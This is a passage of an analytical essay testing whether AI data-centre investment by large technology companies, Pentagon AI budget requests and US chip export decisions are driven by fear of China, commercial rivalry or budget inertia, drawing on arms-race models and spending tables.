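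The reaction coefficients also need careful interpretation. If Google builds more after Microsoft does, a positive *k* between them measures commercial rivalry, not a response to China. Chip prices and demand for AI services can also move the companies' budgets together even if neither company reacts to the other, as the boom did in the example with *k* and *l* at zero. Quarterly accounts since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provide about fifteen observations per company, barely half the number of years that Nincic and Cusack had. A causality test on so short a series would probably find no effect, which would be very weak evidence that none exists.

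Government purchases are a closer match. A defence ministry that buys AI from domestic firms is in the position Klomp and de Haan studied, where a country has its own industry and voters who work in it. Their result suggests looking for election-year increases first in the United States, where AI companies are large and politically influential, rather than in countries that import their chips and models. Finding such an increase would not be enough on its own to show whether threat or commercial interest drives the spending, since the United States also has a rival.

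The method of Nordhaus and colleagues would be the most valuable to borrow, but it is also the hardest to reproduce. They could estimate the risk of conflict because they had records of half a century of disputes. No comparable record exists for races between AI developers or for losses of control, and a probability estimated from a handful of incidents would mostly reflect the estimator's assumptions.

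Hazard threat also differs in a way that none of the arms models covers. The Soviet Union could answer an American missile with one of its own, but an unreliable AI system is not a rival government with a budget. Much of the danger it poses grows with the developer's own purchases of compute, so a model of safety spending would need a term in which a company's or country's own *x* raises the hazard it faces. In Richardson's equations, a state's own arms appear only as a burden on its budget.

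The missile gap applies more directly to AI, because it depended on secrecy rather than on who paid. Outsiders today cannot easily check how much compute a Chinese laboratory has or what its unreleased models can do, just as outsiders in 1959 could not count Soviet missiles. Satellites gave Washington a count that did not come from the Air Force, and independent estimates of chip supplies could partly serve the same purpose for AI.

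## Data-centre investment by the large technology companies

Private companies pay for most AI compute, led by Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These four are listed companies, so they publish their capital expenditure every quarter and answer analysts' questions about it. Outsiders can therefore date their plans far more easily than they could date a Soviet missile programme.

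### Spending before and after ChatGPT

| Billions of dollars | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 32.0 | 28.4 | 159 |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 53.7 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 155 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 83.9 | 39.2 | 75.6 | 251 |
| 2025 | 91.5 | 134.7 | 72.2 | 118.0 | 416 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 51.4 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 45.2 | 210 |
| 2026, planned | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

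The 2025 row comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and most of the other rows come from Fitzgerald's other counts. Other totals differ by several billion dollars because companies define capital expenditure differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that Alphabet reports only cash payments, while Microsoft also includes equipment acquired through finance leases, a form of borrowing. Amazon's figures also include warehouses and delivery vehicles. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for 72 percent of its 2025 total.

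The companies' planned spending for 2026 rose from just over $640 billion in January to $695–725 billion in April and $720–745 billion in July. They have not given totals for 2027, but Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet as expecting a significant increase. In July, analysts expected the four companies to spend nearly $950 billion in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that the bank UBS forecast slower growth, of 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028.

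The four companies together spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, so the boom did not start as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, whose data centres ran ChatGPT, increased its spending by 45 percent, but Alphabet's rose only 2 percent and Meta's fell 12 percent. Amazon cut its total spending by 20 percent, and Fitzgerald records that AWS's infrastructure spending fell for the first time.

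These cuts are hard to reconcile with the threat-driven explanation. The US government had restricted exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds in October 2022, so official concern about Chinese AI was rising while Amazon and Meta spent less. All four companies faced the same threat from China, but their commercial positions differed. Microsoft had to serve ChatGPT's users, while Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic and had more cloud capacity than its slowing sales required. Building delays explain some of the difference, since Google needed more than a year to increase its construction much, but they can't explain why Amazon and Meta cut their spending.

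### What companies tell investors and governments

On the earnings calls of October 2026, executives mainly cited customer demand to justify their spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon predicted that AWS could grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet disclosed $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year.

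Meta has no large cloud business that could rent out spare capacity, so it justifies its investment differently. It told investors that its AI model, Muse, needed a lot of compute to run, but that it expected to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Muse would then make money once its revenue had grown. Meta is therefore building for customers it hopes to win, which is riskier than building to meet orders that exceed its capacity.

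Executives also fear losing to one another. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Alphabet has a particular reason to think so, because chatbots could replace its search engine. Growth in search revenue slowed to 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from 17 percent in the second. According to Finance.ua, Google's managers admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Google may be weakening its most profitable business by building AI, but if it stopped, a competitor could take its users.

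China does come up on these calls. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that an open-source standard for AI was coming and that America's "national advantage" required an American one, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*. He also praised an administration that "prioritizes American technology winning", according to Fortune (2025). But he made the first remark in defence of Meta's practice of giving its models away, and the second was about politics; he used neither to explain why Meta needed a particular amount of compute.

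That month Microsoft gave different audiences different reasons for the same spending. On 3 January its president, Brad Smith, published *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, an essay on policy for the incoming Trump administration. He announced that Microsoft would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the fiscal year ending that June, and presented the investment as part of a contest with China to supply AI to the world. Later that month Microsoft told investors that it was responding to "strong demand signals", including orders customers had already signed.

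Smith may have been sincere despite the difference, since a company with both motives would talk to investors about returns and to officials about the national interest. But what the company told investors is better evidence of its motives. Companies can be punished under securities law for misleading shareholders about their business, while exaggerating a race with China carries little legal risk.

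### DeepSeek and the plans for 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek reported very low costs, including about $6 million for the final training run of the earlier model it built R1 on. The next day, executives from OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. R&D World puts the planned investment at $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately.

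Investors reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for a company in American stock-market history, according to CRN's *Google Q4 2024 Earnings*. Stargate came before the sell-off, so it can't have been a response to it, and one day was too short to arrange such a venture in response to R1. Builders had started work at its first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024.

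Longstanding fear of China may still have contributed to the investment. OpenAI promised that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, and Trump named China as a competitor at the announcement. But Stargate's $500 billion was a statement of intent, and a company with a commercial reason to build also had an incentive to describe its plans in terms the president would like.

The plans of the four large companies offer a better test, because each had told investors something about 2025 before the sell-off.

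| Company | Before 27 January 2025 | First results afterwards | Actual spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 January: about $80 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025 | 29 January: same plan, with slower growth in the following year | $118.0 billion |
| Meta | 24 January: $60–65 billion | 29 January: unchanged | $72.2 billion |
| Alphabet | October 2024: an increase, with no total | 4 February: about $75 billion | $91.5 billion |
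| Amazon | October 2024: more than in 2024, with no total | 6 February: about $105 billion | $134.7 billion |

Meta is the clearest case. Zuckerberg posted its spending plan on Facebook three days before the sell-off, and the amount was well above analysts' estimates (Fortune, 2025). Five days after the post, he defended the spending against the suggestion that DeepSeek had made it unnecessary, and he did not change the amount (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He thought it was too early to judge what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure and capital expenditure.

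Alphabet's case is less clear because it gave its first total after the shock. Wall Street had expected about $58 billion, according to the Deccan Herald, and the extra $17 billion could have been a response to DeepSeek, which would support the threat-driven explanation. But Alphabet planned to spend $16–18 billion in the first quarter, RTÉ reported. Four quarters at that rate come to $64–72 billion, so Alphabet was already building at close to its full-year pace. Fitzgerald points out that such spending takes years to prepare, because companies must first secure permits, power and equipment.

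Alphabet gave commercial reasons for its investment. Its finance chief said the company had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity, according to Data Center Dynamics. Pichai argued that as AI became cheaper to use, more uses for it would become practical. DeepSeek's low costs would then increase demand for compute.

Microsoft's plans had begun to change before DeepSeek's release. In late 2024 it slowed some construction and gave up leases on a large amount of data-centre capacity while it renegotiated its relationship with OpenAI. Two days after the sell-off it still told investors that its capital expenditure would grow more slowly. According to Platformonomics, the company reversed that guidance a quarter later. The reversal could have been a delayed response to DeepSeek's release, but the original slowdown began when Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI changed, without any change in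 the Chinese threat.

All four companies spent more in 2025 than their early plans implied, Amazon by 28 percent and Alphabet by 22 percent. DeepSeek might have contributed to those increases. But their combined spending rose 66 percent in 2025 after rising 62 percent in 2024, so growth barely changed after the DeepSeek shock, which many people compared to Sputnik.

R1's strength gave the companies a reason to build more, but its low cost gave them a reason to build less, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Investors sold shares in Nvidia, which would have gained from an American effort to outbuild China, so they clearly paid more attention to the low cost. The companies' explanations suggest that they, too, thought mostly about demand and cost. January 2025 is therefore evidence against the threat-driven explanation for private compute, though weaker evidence than the calm response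 alone would suggest.

### Rivalry between firms

In the Bennett School essay, Cambridge economist Diane Coyle describes how people project a struggle between companies onto nations. She calls that struggle oligopolistic rivalry, meaning competition among a few large firms that watch each other closely. It is close to a zero-sum game, since a customer who moves to one firm is lost to another.

A simple contest model shows how much spending this can produce without any foreign threat. Suppose that *n* firms compete for a market worth *R* a year, and each firm's share of the market equals its share of total capacity. A firm that spends *x* while its competitors together spend *Y* makes a profit of

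*Rx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The firm should add capacity until another dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar of revenue. That happens when *RY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all the firms are alike, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and each one spends

*x* = *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

In a market worth 100, two firms spend 25 each, for a total of 50, while four firms spend 18.75 each, for a total of 75. Each firm builds because the others do, much as the states in Richardson's model arm because their rivals do.

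If a Chinese firm competes for the same customers, each of the five firms spends 16, so the four American firms' total falls from 75 to 64. They spend more than before only if the market grows by more than about 17 percent, to above 117. Pichai's argument about cheaper AI is in effect a forecast that the market will grow that much. The real market is growing in any case, and some capacity serves new customers without taking any from competitors, so the model overstates how much of the spending is wasteful.

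Coyle argues that nations are in a different position because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that many countries can use to grow at once. A French hospital that uses an American model does not make American hospitals worse off. Countries also depend on one another to build AI systems. Components make up about two-thirds of international trade in manufactured goods, and few countries could make all the parts of a data centre. A government that treats its leading firm's market share as a measure of national security may therefore protect the firm's profits without making the country safer.

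Coyle's argument is strongest for economic growth. Military advantage can be closer to zero-sum, because a country that can find its rival's submarines makes that rival less secure. Coyle also notes that the leading firms are American and Chinese, so in some markets the commercial rivalry is between the two countries.

A mistaken comparison can also affect policy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the collection that includes Coyle's essay, warns that talk of a race can become self-fulfilling. Companies may be competing for customers while officials help them in the belief that the country is in a race with China.

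### Permits, power, land and tariffs

Government help with power supply is the best evidence that threat affects private compute purchases. A company that wants to build ten data centres but can find power for only six will build six. If a government worried about China provides power for two more, the company will build eight. It still builds for profit, but two of the eight were built because of the perceived threat.

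Presidents of both parties have offered such help on security grounds. On 14 January 2025 Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to make federal land available for AI data centres, on condition that developers supplied enough new clean power. Six days later Trump declared a national energy emergency, and at the Stargate announcement he promised to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity. In July 2025 he replaced Biden's order with one that shortened environmental reviews for large data centres and the power plants serving them. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for development, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

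Tariff relief can be worth more to a company than land. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under a law on imports that threaten national security, but exempted chips for American data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent at most about $33 billion on servers and networking equipment, which was about 65 percent of its technical-infrastructure investment. A 25 percent tariff on all of that equipment would have raised the quarter's costs by at most about $8 billion. The actual saving was surely smaller, because the tariff covered only some chips and chips are only part of a server's price.

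These measures address real limits. Microsoft's 2023 annual report listed land with building permits, predictable energy and the supply of AI chips among its data centres' needs. More recently, the credit-rating agency Moody's found that a grid connection in northern Virginia could take years, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. A president has limited power to speed up permits and connections, because states, local authorities and utilities decide most land-use permits and grid connections. Voters' opposition to data centres may also slow these decisions.

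The four companies' spending rose 62 percent in 2024, before any of these orders, which suggests that federal help sped up a boom that had already begun. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much less the companies would have built without that help. Such an estimate can't be made from national totals. It would require comparing similar projects with and without federal help, and checking when each company first committed to build.

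A government that helped data centres mainly for security reasons should give priority to sites that protect AI models from theft or serve the armed forces. Under Trump's July order, a data centre could qualify for help with $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand, without showing any military use. Such broad terms would make sense if officials believed that all American compute adds to national strength, but they are also the terms the industry would want for itself.

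### What a slump would show

If investment fell while China's AI capability stayed the same or grew, that would be the clearest test yet in AI of the threat-driven explanation. In a Bank of America survey in November 2026, 52 percent of fund managers already expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a cut in investment within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only 16 percent wanted companies to invest more.

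Their doubts come from the companies' finances. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was about $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Moody's has warned that higher borrowing costs could eventually restrain spending. Customers were still interested in the summer, however. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget.

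If returns drive spending, Amazon and Meta should cut before Microsoft, because Microsoft still covers its investment with cash from its operations and Meta has no large cloud business to bring in rent. Fear of China would not explain that order. A general cut after customers cancelled their contracts would be even stronger evidence that returns drive spending, since no change in China would have caused it.

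A fall in spending would prove little if it were caused by late deliveries, like Microsoft's, or by more efficient chips that provide the same compute for less money. Spending could also stay high for a while after companies had lost confidence, because they would still have to pay for what they had ordered. New orders and leases would show a change of mind sooner than capital expenditure would.

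The government's response to a slump in investment would provide separate evidence. If officials believed the country's security depended on private data centres, they would have reason to replace the lost investment with public loans or purchases. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies and said others would take the place of any that failed. If the government refused to pay during an actual slump, that would suggest either that officials did not consider the threat serious enough to justify the cost, or that they expected other firms to finish the data centres.

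## Pentagon purchases of AI and compute

The US Defense Department (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, exists to deal with foreign enemies, has no customers to win and spends public money. The threat-driven explanation should therefore fit it better than any other buyer of AI.

### From $800 million to $46 billion

| Fiscal year | Request | What the figure covers | Share of the Pentagon's total request |
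|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $0.8 billion | AI programmes | 0.1% |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI programmes | 0.2% |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous systems, mostly drones, with some AI | 1.4% |
| 2027 | $46.0 billion | AI infrastructure only | 3.2% |

The four figures count different things, but changes in definition could not explain a rise this large. The 2027 request for AI infrastructure is about 26 times the entire AI request for 2024.

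Fear of China doesn't explain the timing well. The Pentagon had already named China as a strategic competitor in its 2018 strategy, yet it asked for only $1.8 billion a year for AI in both 2024 and 2025. The technology and private spending on data centres changed much faster in those years than the official view of China did. A new administration that wanted a far larger military budget also took office in 2025.

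Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission urged the Pentagon to increase AI research spending about five-fold, to $8 billion a year by 2025. Cowan writes in *The Soldier's Servant*, an essay critical of the data-centre boom, that the commission's governing metaphor was Sputnik and that many of its members would build the systems it called for.

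Several of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked for likely suppliers. The chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. Others, such as José-Marie Griffiths, a university president, had no AI business. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. The four companies were also the leading American cloud providers, so they might well have won without a seat on the commission.

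The commission's advice had little effect on the budget at first. Its $8 billion target implies a starting level of about $1.6 billion, twice the Pentagon's 2021 request, so the commission was probably counting more programmes. Even doubling the 2025 request to allow for that gives less than half the target. A panel with a mandate from Congress and members from four of the country's largest technology companies should have been an unusually effective lobby. Its failure to change the budget by 2025 fits budget inertia better than either of the main explanations.

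### Contracts grew faster than purchases

Contracts show what the Pentagon did rather than what it requested. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared federal AI contracts in the periods leading up to August 2022 and August 2023. As Henshall reported in TIME, their potential value rose almost 1,200 percent, from $355 million to $4.6 billion, and the Pentagon accounted for nearly all of the increase.

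| Pentagon AI contracts | To August 2022 | To August 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential value | $269 million | $4.3 billion | 16-fold |
| Sum committed | $190 million | $557 million | 3-fold |
| Committed share of potential value | 71% | 13% | |

Potential value is the most the Pentagon would spend if it extended every contract to its fullest terms. The Pentagon had committed only $367 million, or 9 percent, of the roughly $4 billion increase.

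The gap between committed and potential value may reflect how new the contracts are. If the Pentagon signs a five-year contract worth up to $100 million and orders $15 million of work in the first year, it has committed 15 percent of the potential value, even if it later orders the rest. Many new contracts of this kind would produce the pattern that Brookings found. But officials may also set a high ceiling without expecting to reach it, because doing so has little downside for the agency and saves it from running a new competition later.

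Threat and commercial interest can each explain a high contract ceiling. An official worried about China would want to be able to buy quickly, and a supplier would want a large contract to show its investors. The tripling of committed money is better evidence that the Pentagon wanted more AI, but it came in the year ChatGPT appeared. The reason could equally be that the threat had grown or that the technology had started to work.

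Reports of individual deals can still confuse a contract's ceiling with the amount paid. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts with ceilings of $200 million each. Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) puts the Pentagon's payments to xAI at $200 million or more. That figure matches the ceiling, so the actual payments may be much smaller.

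### What the $46 billion would buy

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request, published in April 2026, totals $1.45 trillion, with $1.1 trillion to come through regular appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" under reconciliation.

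The largest line, $29.5 billion, goes to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes it as a plan for hardened data centres at several sites. The centres would be approved for highly classified work and contain supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models.

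The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, would get $12.3 billion and $4.2 billion in two separate budget lines. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, interprets the budget documents as allocating the larger sum to data centres, with their cooling, power and secure rooms, and the smaller to modular data centres, cabling and encryption devices. If both descriptions are right, both lines would pay for data-centre buildings, and the Pentagon's overview does not explain how they differ.

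"Sovereign" means that the government would own and control the computers instead of relying on commercial cloud providers, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. But the plan includes some facilities that contractors would own and operate. It also covers regional computing centres at home and abroad, some beside military commands, and computers in containers for use in the field.

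The overview names no suppliers. Nvidia would probably gain the most, since it makes most of the advanced AI chips, and server makers and builders would also gain. The cloud companies represented on the 2021 commission would gain less from the plan than from a rental contract of the same size, which counts against the idea that they wrote it for their own benefit. But the Pentagon would still need AI models to run on its computers, and private companies own the best models.

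### Are the purchases matched to a military need?

If a threat drives a budget, officials should be able to connect each purchase to a military task. The overview does this for missiles. It requests $4.8 billion for 373 THAAD ballistic missile interceptors, partly to replace those fired in the previous year. A legislator can work out that each costs about $12.8 million and ask how many the Army has left.

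The AI infrastructure lines give no quantities, such as the number of chips, the amount of computing power or the number of users. The overview partly specifies the $53.6 billion drone programme. It gives no total number of drones, but it divides the money into five parts, sets aims such as protecting more than 250 sites from drone attack, and cites lessons from recent wars.

The reasons given for the AI infrastructure are mostly administrative. The Pentagon has bought GPUs in scattered clusters, which it considers inefficient, and central purchasing would increase its buying power. The overview promises a lasting strategic advantage but names no rival. When DefenseScoop asked about the plan, a Pentagon official cited the White House's AI Action Plan and said the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government, a much wider purpose than defence.

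Officials made the case about China in a closed briefing for Republican senators in August, according to an Axios report relayed by Gökmen (2026) in *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the senators that keeping the American advantage required significant AI spending. The briefing included classified material, and officials excluded Democrats.

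Officials may therefore have had a threat in mind even if a public document names none. But the omission leaves outsiders unable to judge the claim, much as secrecy did during the missile gap. The officials who chose the evidence were also asking for the money, and the senators most likely to challenge them were not present.

### Suppliers, bases and voters

Apart from the $46 billion, the Pentagon is leasing land on its bases to private data-centre developers. XYZ.pl's *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli* reports that the investment firm Carlyle is to build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas by 2027, and the data-centre company CyrusOne on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by 2029. The Army says taxpayers will pay nothing up front.

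Many members of Congress want closer checks on these projects. If they wanted the projects for local jobs, they should be competing for them instead. Representative John Garamendi, a Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon study each site's use of power and water before signing an agreement. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, said that residents could expect Congress to assess the burden. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House spending bill now requires scrutiny of such projects.

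Data centres bring fewer of the benefits that usually attract politicians. A shipyard employs thousands of people for decades, while a data centre needs few workers once it is running. It can also strain the local grid. Mother Jones reports that the Fort Bliss site could need more power than all of El Paso. Opponents of the extra reviews responded with the race argument.

A dispute over Chinese parts set security against private investment more directly. The House Armed Services Committee accepted a proposal from Representative Cory Mills, a Republican, to ban Chinese-built components from data centres on military bases. The Army called the standard "unworkable" and warned that it would drive away more than $1.3 billion of private capital. An agency concerned only with the rival threat should have welcomed some version of the ban. The Army may have been right to object, since a rule covering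 every minor part could prevent any data centre from being built, but its stated objection was about losing commercial partners.

The Pentagon has also used its authority on behalf of a supplier. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, supported xAI in a legal dispute over whether the company could avoid permitting. His filing called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's model, a matter of "paramount national security". He wrote that the military had used Grok to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. If that is accurate, the model has a real military use. But the count does not show whether Grok improved the choice of targets, and Stanley wrote to help the company that sells it.

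New suppliers still receive little of the Pentagon's money. Defence-technology companies backed by private investors get less than 1 percent of its contract dollars, according to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. The interest-driven explanation predicts this, but the share would probably be small anyway because ships and aircraft cost so much.

A newcomer can also become a supplier that others can't displace. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators complained that SpaceX, another Musk company, had won two space programme awards, worth $4.16 billion and $2.29 billion, without meaningful competition. The committee wants to spend more on both programmes, but with several suppliers.

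### What Congress did with the request

MeriTalk reports that Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had deliberately put critical priorities in the reconciliation package to gain flexibility in how and when it spent the money. The Pentagon had also sought money through reconciliation for fiscal 2026. Defense One's *DOD's budget request finally drops* (2025) describes a request for $113 billion through reconciliation on top of a regular request of $848.3 billion. Republicans had approved about $150 billion for defence through reconciliation.

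Leading Republicans objected this time. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, said another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". The committee wanted to fund recurring purchases through annual appropriations.

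Their objection applies well to AI hardware, because chips become outdated quickly. If two-thirds of the $29.5 billion went to equipment that lasted five years, replacing it would cost about $4 billion a year. That is more than twice the Pentagon's entire AI request for 2024, and a single reconciliation bill would not cover this recurring cost.

The policy committees also left the $350 billion out of their bills, though they supported military AI in other ways. The Senate's version would allow a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who opposed the House spending bill, say it would let the defence secretary cut $1 billion on the assumption that AI tools will bring savings.

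On 16 November, Senate appropriators published a bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding. MeriTalk lists the main items. Some of the Senate amounts in the table also include money from the regular request.

| Item | Requested through reconciliation | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | $47.0 billion | $47.2 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
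| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | $6.2 billion |
| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | no amount reported |

The threat-driven explanation fits the munitions spending well. The war with Iran had used up interceptors, and the committee funded replacements. To make room, it cut the Navy's shipbuilding request by about $18.5 billion while adding $10 billion for THAAD interceptors and $11 billion for Patriot missiles, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Cuts Navy Shipbuilding and Battleship Funds* (2026). Shipbuilders are as well established in Washington as missile makers, so political connections alone don't explain the choice. The committee's chair, Susan Collins, represents Maine, which has a large naval shipyard, though the cuts may not have affected it.

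AI infrastructure was a new programme with no stock to replenish and no stated quantity. The Pentagon had requested no regular funding for at least one part of it, the $4.2 billion line. Most existing programmes were already in the regular budget, so a failed reconciliation bill would hurt new programmes first, as budget inertia predicts.

President Trump kept pressing for the whole package, but its prospects worsened after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He said any smaller bill would have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

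By early December, reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. The government was running on a stopgap law that expired on 11 December, and Congress had enacted none of its 12 annual spending bills. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process for another stopgap, which might also include the annual defence policy bill (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The policy bill would authorise $1.14 trillion but not provide the money. Congress had by then appropriated none of the $46 billion.

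The White House had meanwhile sent Congress a list of programmes that needed extra money in the next stopgap funding bill. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* mentions $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes, but no AI infrastructure. The published list is incomplete, so the omission is only a hint that the administration considered AI infrastructure less urgent.

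In debating the package, legislators argued about the Iran war, the size of the whole defence budget and the use of reconciliation. They never voted on the $46 billion separately, so the package's failure does not show that Congress doubted the value of military AI.

### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Contractors do not control the evidence of military demand that wars provide. In Ukraine, both armies use small drones in very large numbers, and each side jams the radio links that guide the other's drones. AI helps because a drone that can recognise its target does not need a link for the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukrainian units have good reason to abandon equipment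 that doesn't work, so their continued use of these systems is strong evidence that they need them.

But that need is mostly for cheap drones with small onboard chips, so it supports the Pentagon's drone request much better than its request for data centres. Michael seems to have the same priority. Smith reports that he said in June that the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to protect its drone programmes if reconciliation failed. Such a cut would hurt established contractors, so it would be good evidence for the threat-driven explanation if the Pentagon carried it out.

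Large computers have military uses too, such as searching satellite images and combining reports from many sensors. The Pentagon's main system for this work is Maven, supplied by the software company Palantir. In May 2025 the department raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, citing growing demand from military commands. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, that would be less than 3 percent of the $46 billion.

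The war with Iran made some AI harder to buy. Lackey explains that commands usually pay for AI software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the war had drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $21 billion to replenish munitions. President Trump had ordered faster adoption of AI earlier that month, but the request included no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". A serious threat can reduce spending on AI when soldiers need something else more urgently.

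Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he discloses its commercial interest in the funding he asks for. His article shows a contractor asking for money that the White House left out of a funding request. Lobbying disclosures would reveal little more about the $46 billion, because American companies report their total lobbying spending and the subjects they raise, but not how much they spend lobbying on each programme.

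Records of computer use would be better evidence of the need for the data centres. If military commands have been waiting for computing time on urgent work, the Pentagon could publish the length of the queue and the capacity needed to clear it without revealing what the work is. Congress could then compare the capacity needed with the price, as it does for interceptors.

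## American AI chip sales to China

Security and profit usually conflict when the US government decides whether Nvidia may sell an AI chip to China. A government guided by the threat from China should refuse because the chip would strengthen a rival, while one guided by Nvidia's commercial interest should permit the sale. These decisions are the clearest test in AI of which motive drives policy, because Washington has faced the same choice about the same company and rival repeatedly since 2022 and has reversed itself.

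| Date | US decision | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the most advanced AI chips | Expected to lose up to $400 million of sales |
| October 2023 | Restricts weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Asked for a pause |
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20, another chip designed to comply | Opposed the block |
| July 2025 | Releases the H20 | Lobbied for release |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows the much faster H200, on conditions | Lobbied for approval |
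| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries | Had warned in July of a material effect on its business |

### Two refusals

At the end of August 2022, the US government told Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Nvidia expected to lose $400 million, about 7 percent of its forecast revenue for the quarter. Its shares fell 6.5 percent in after-hours trading, as McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022).

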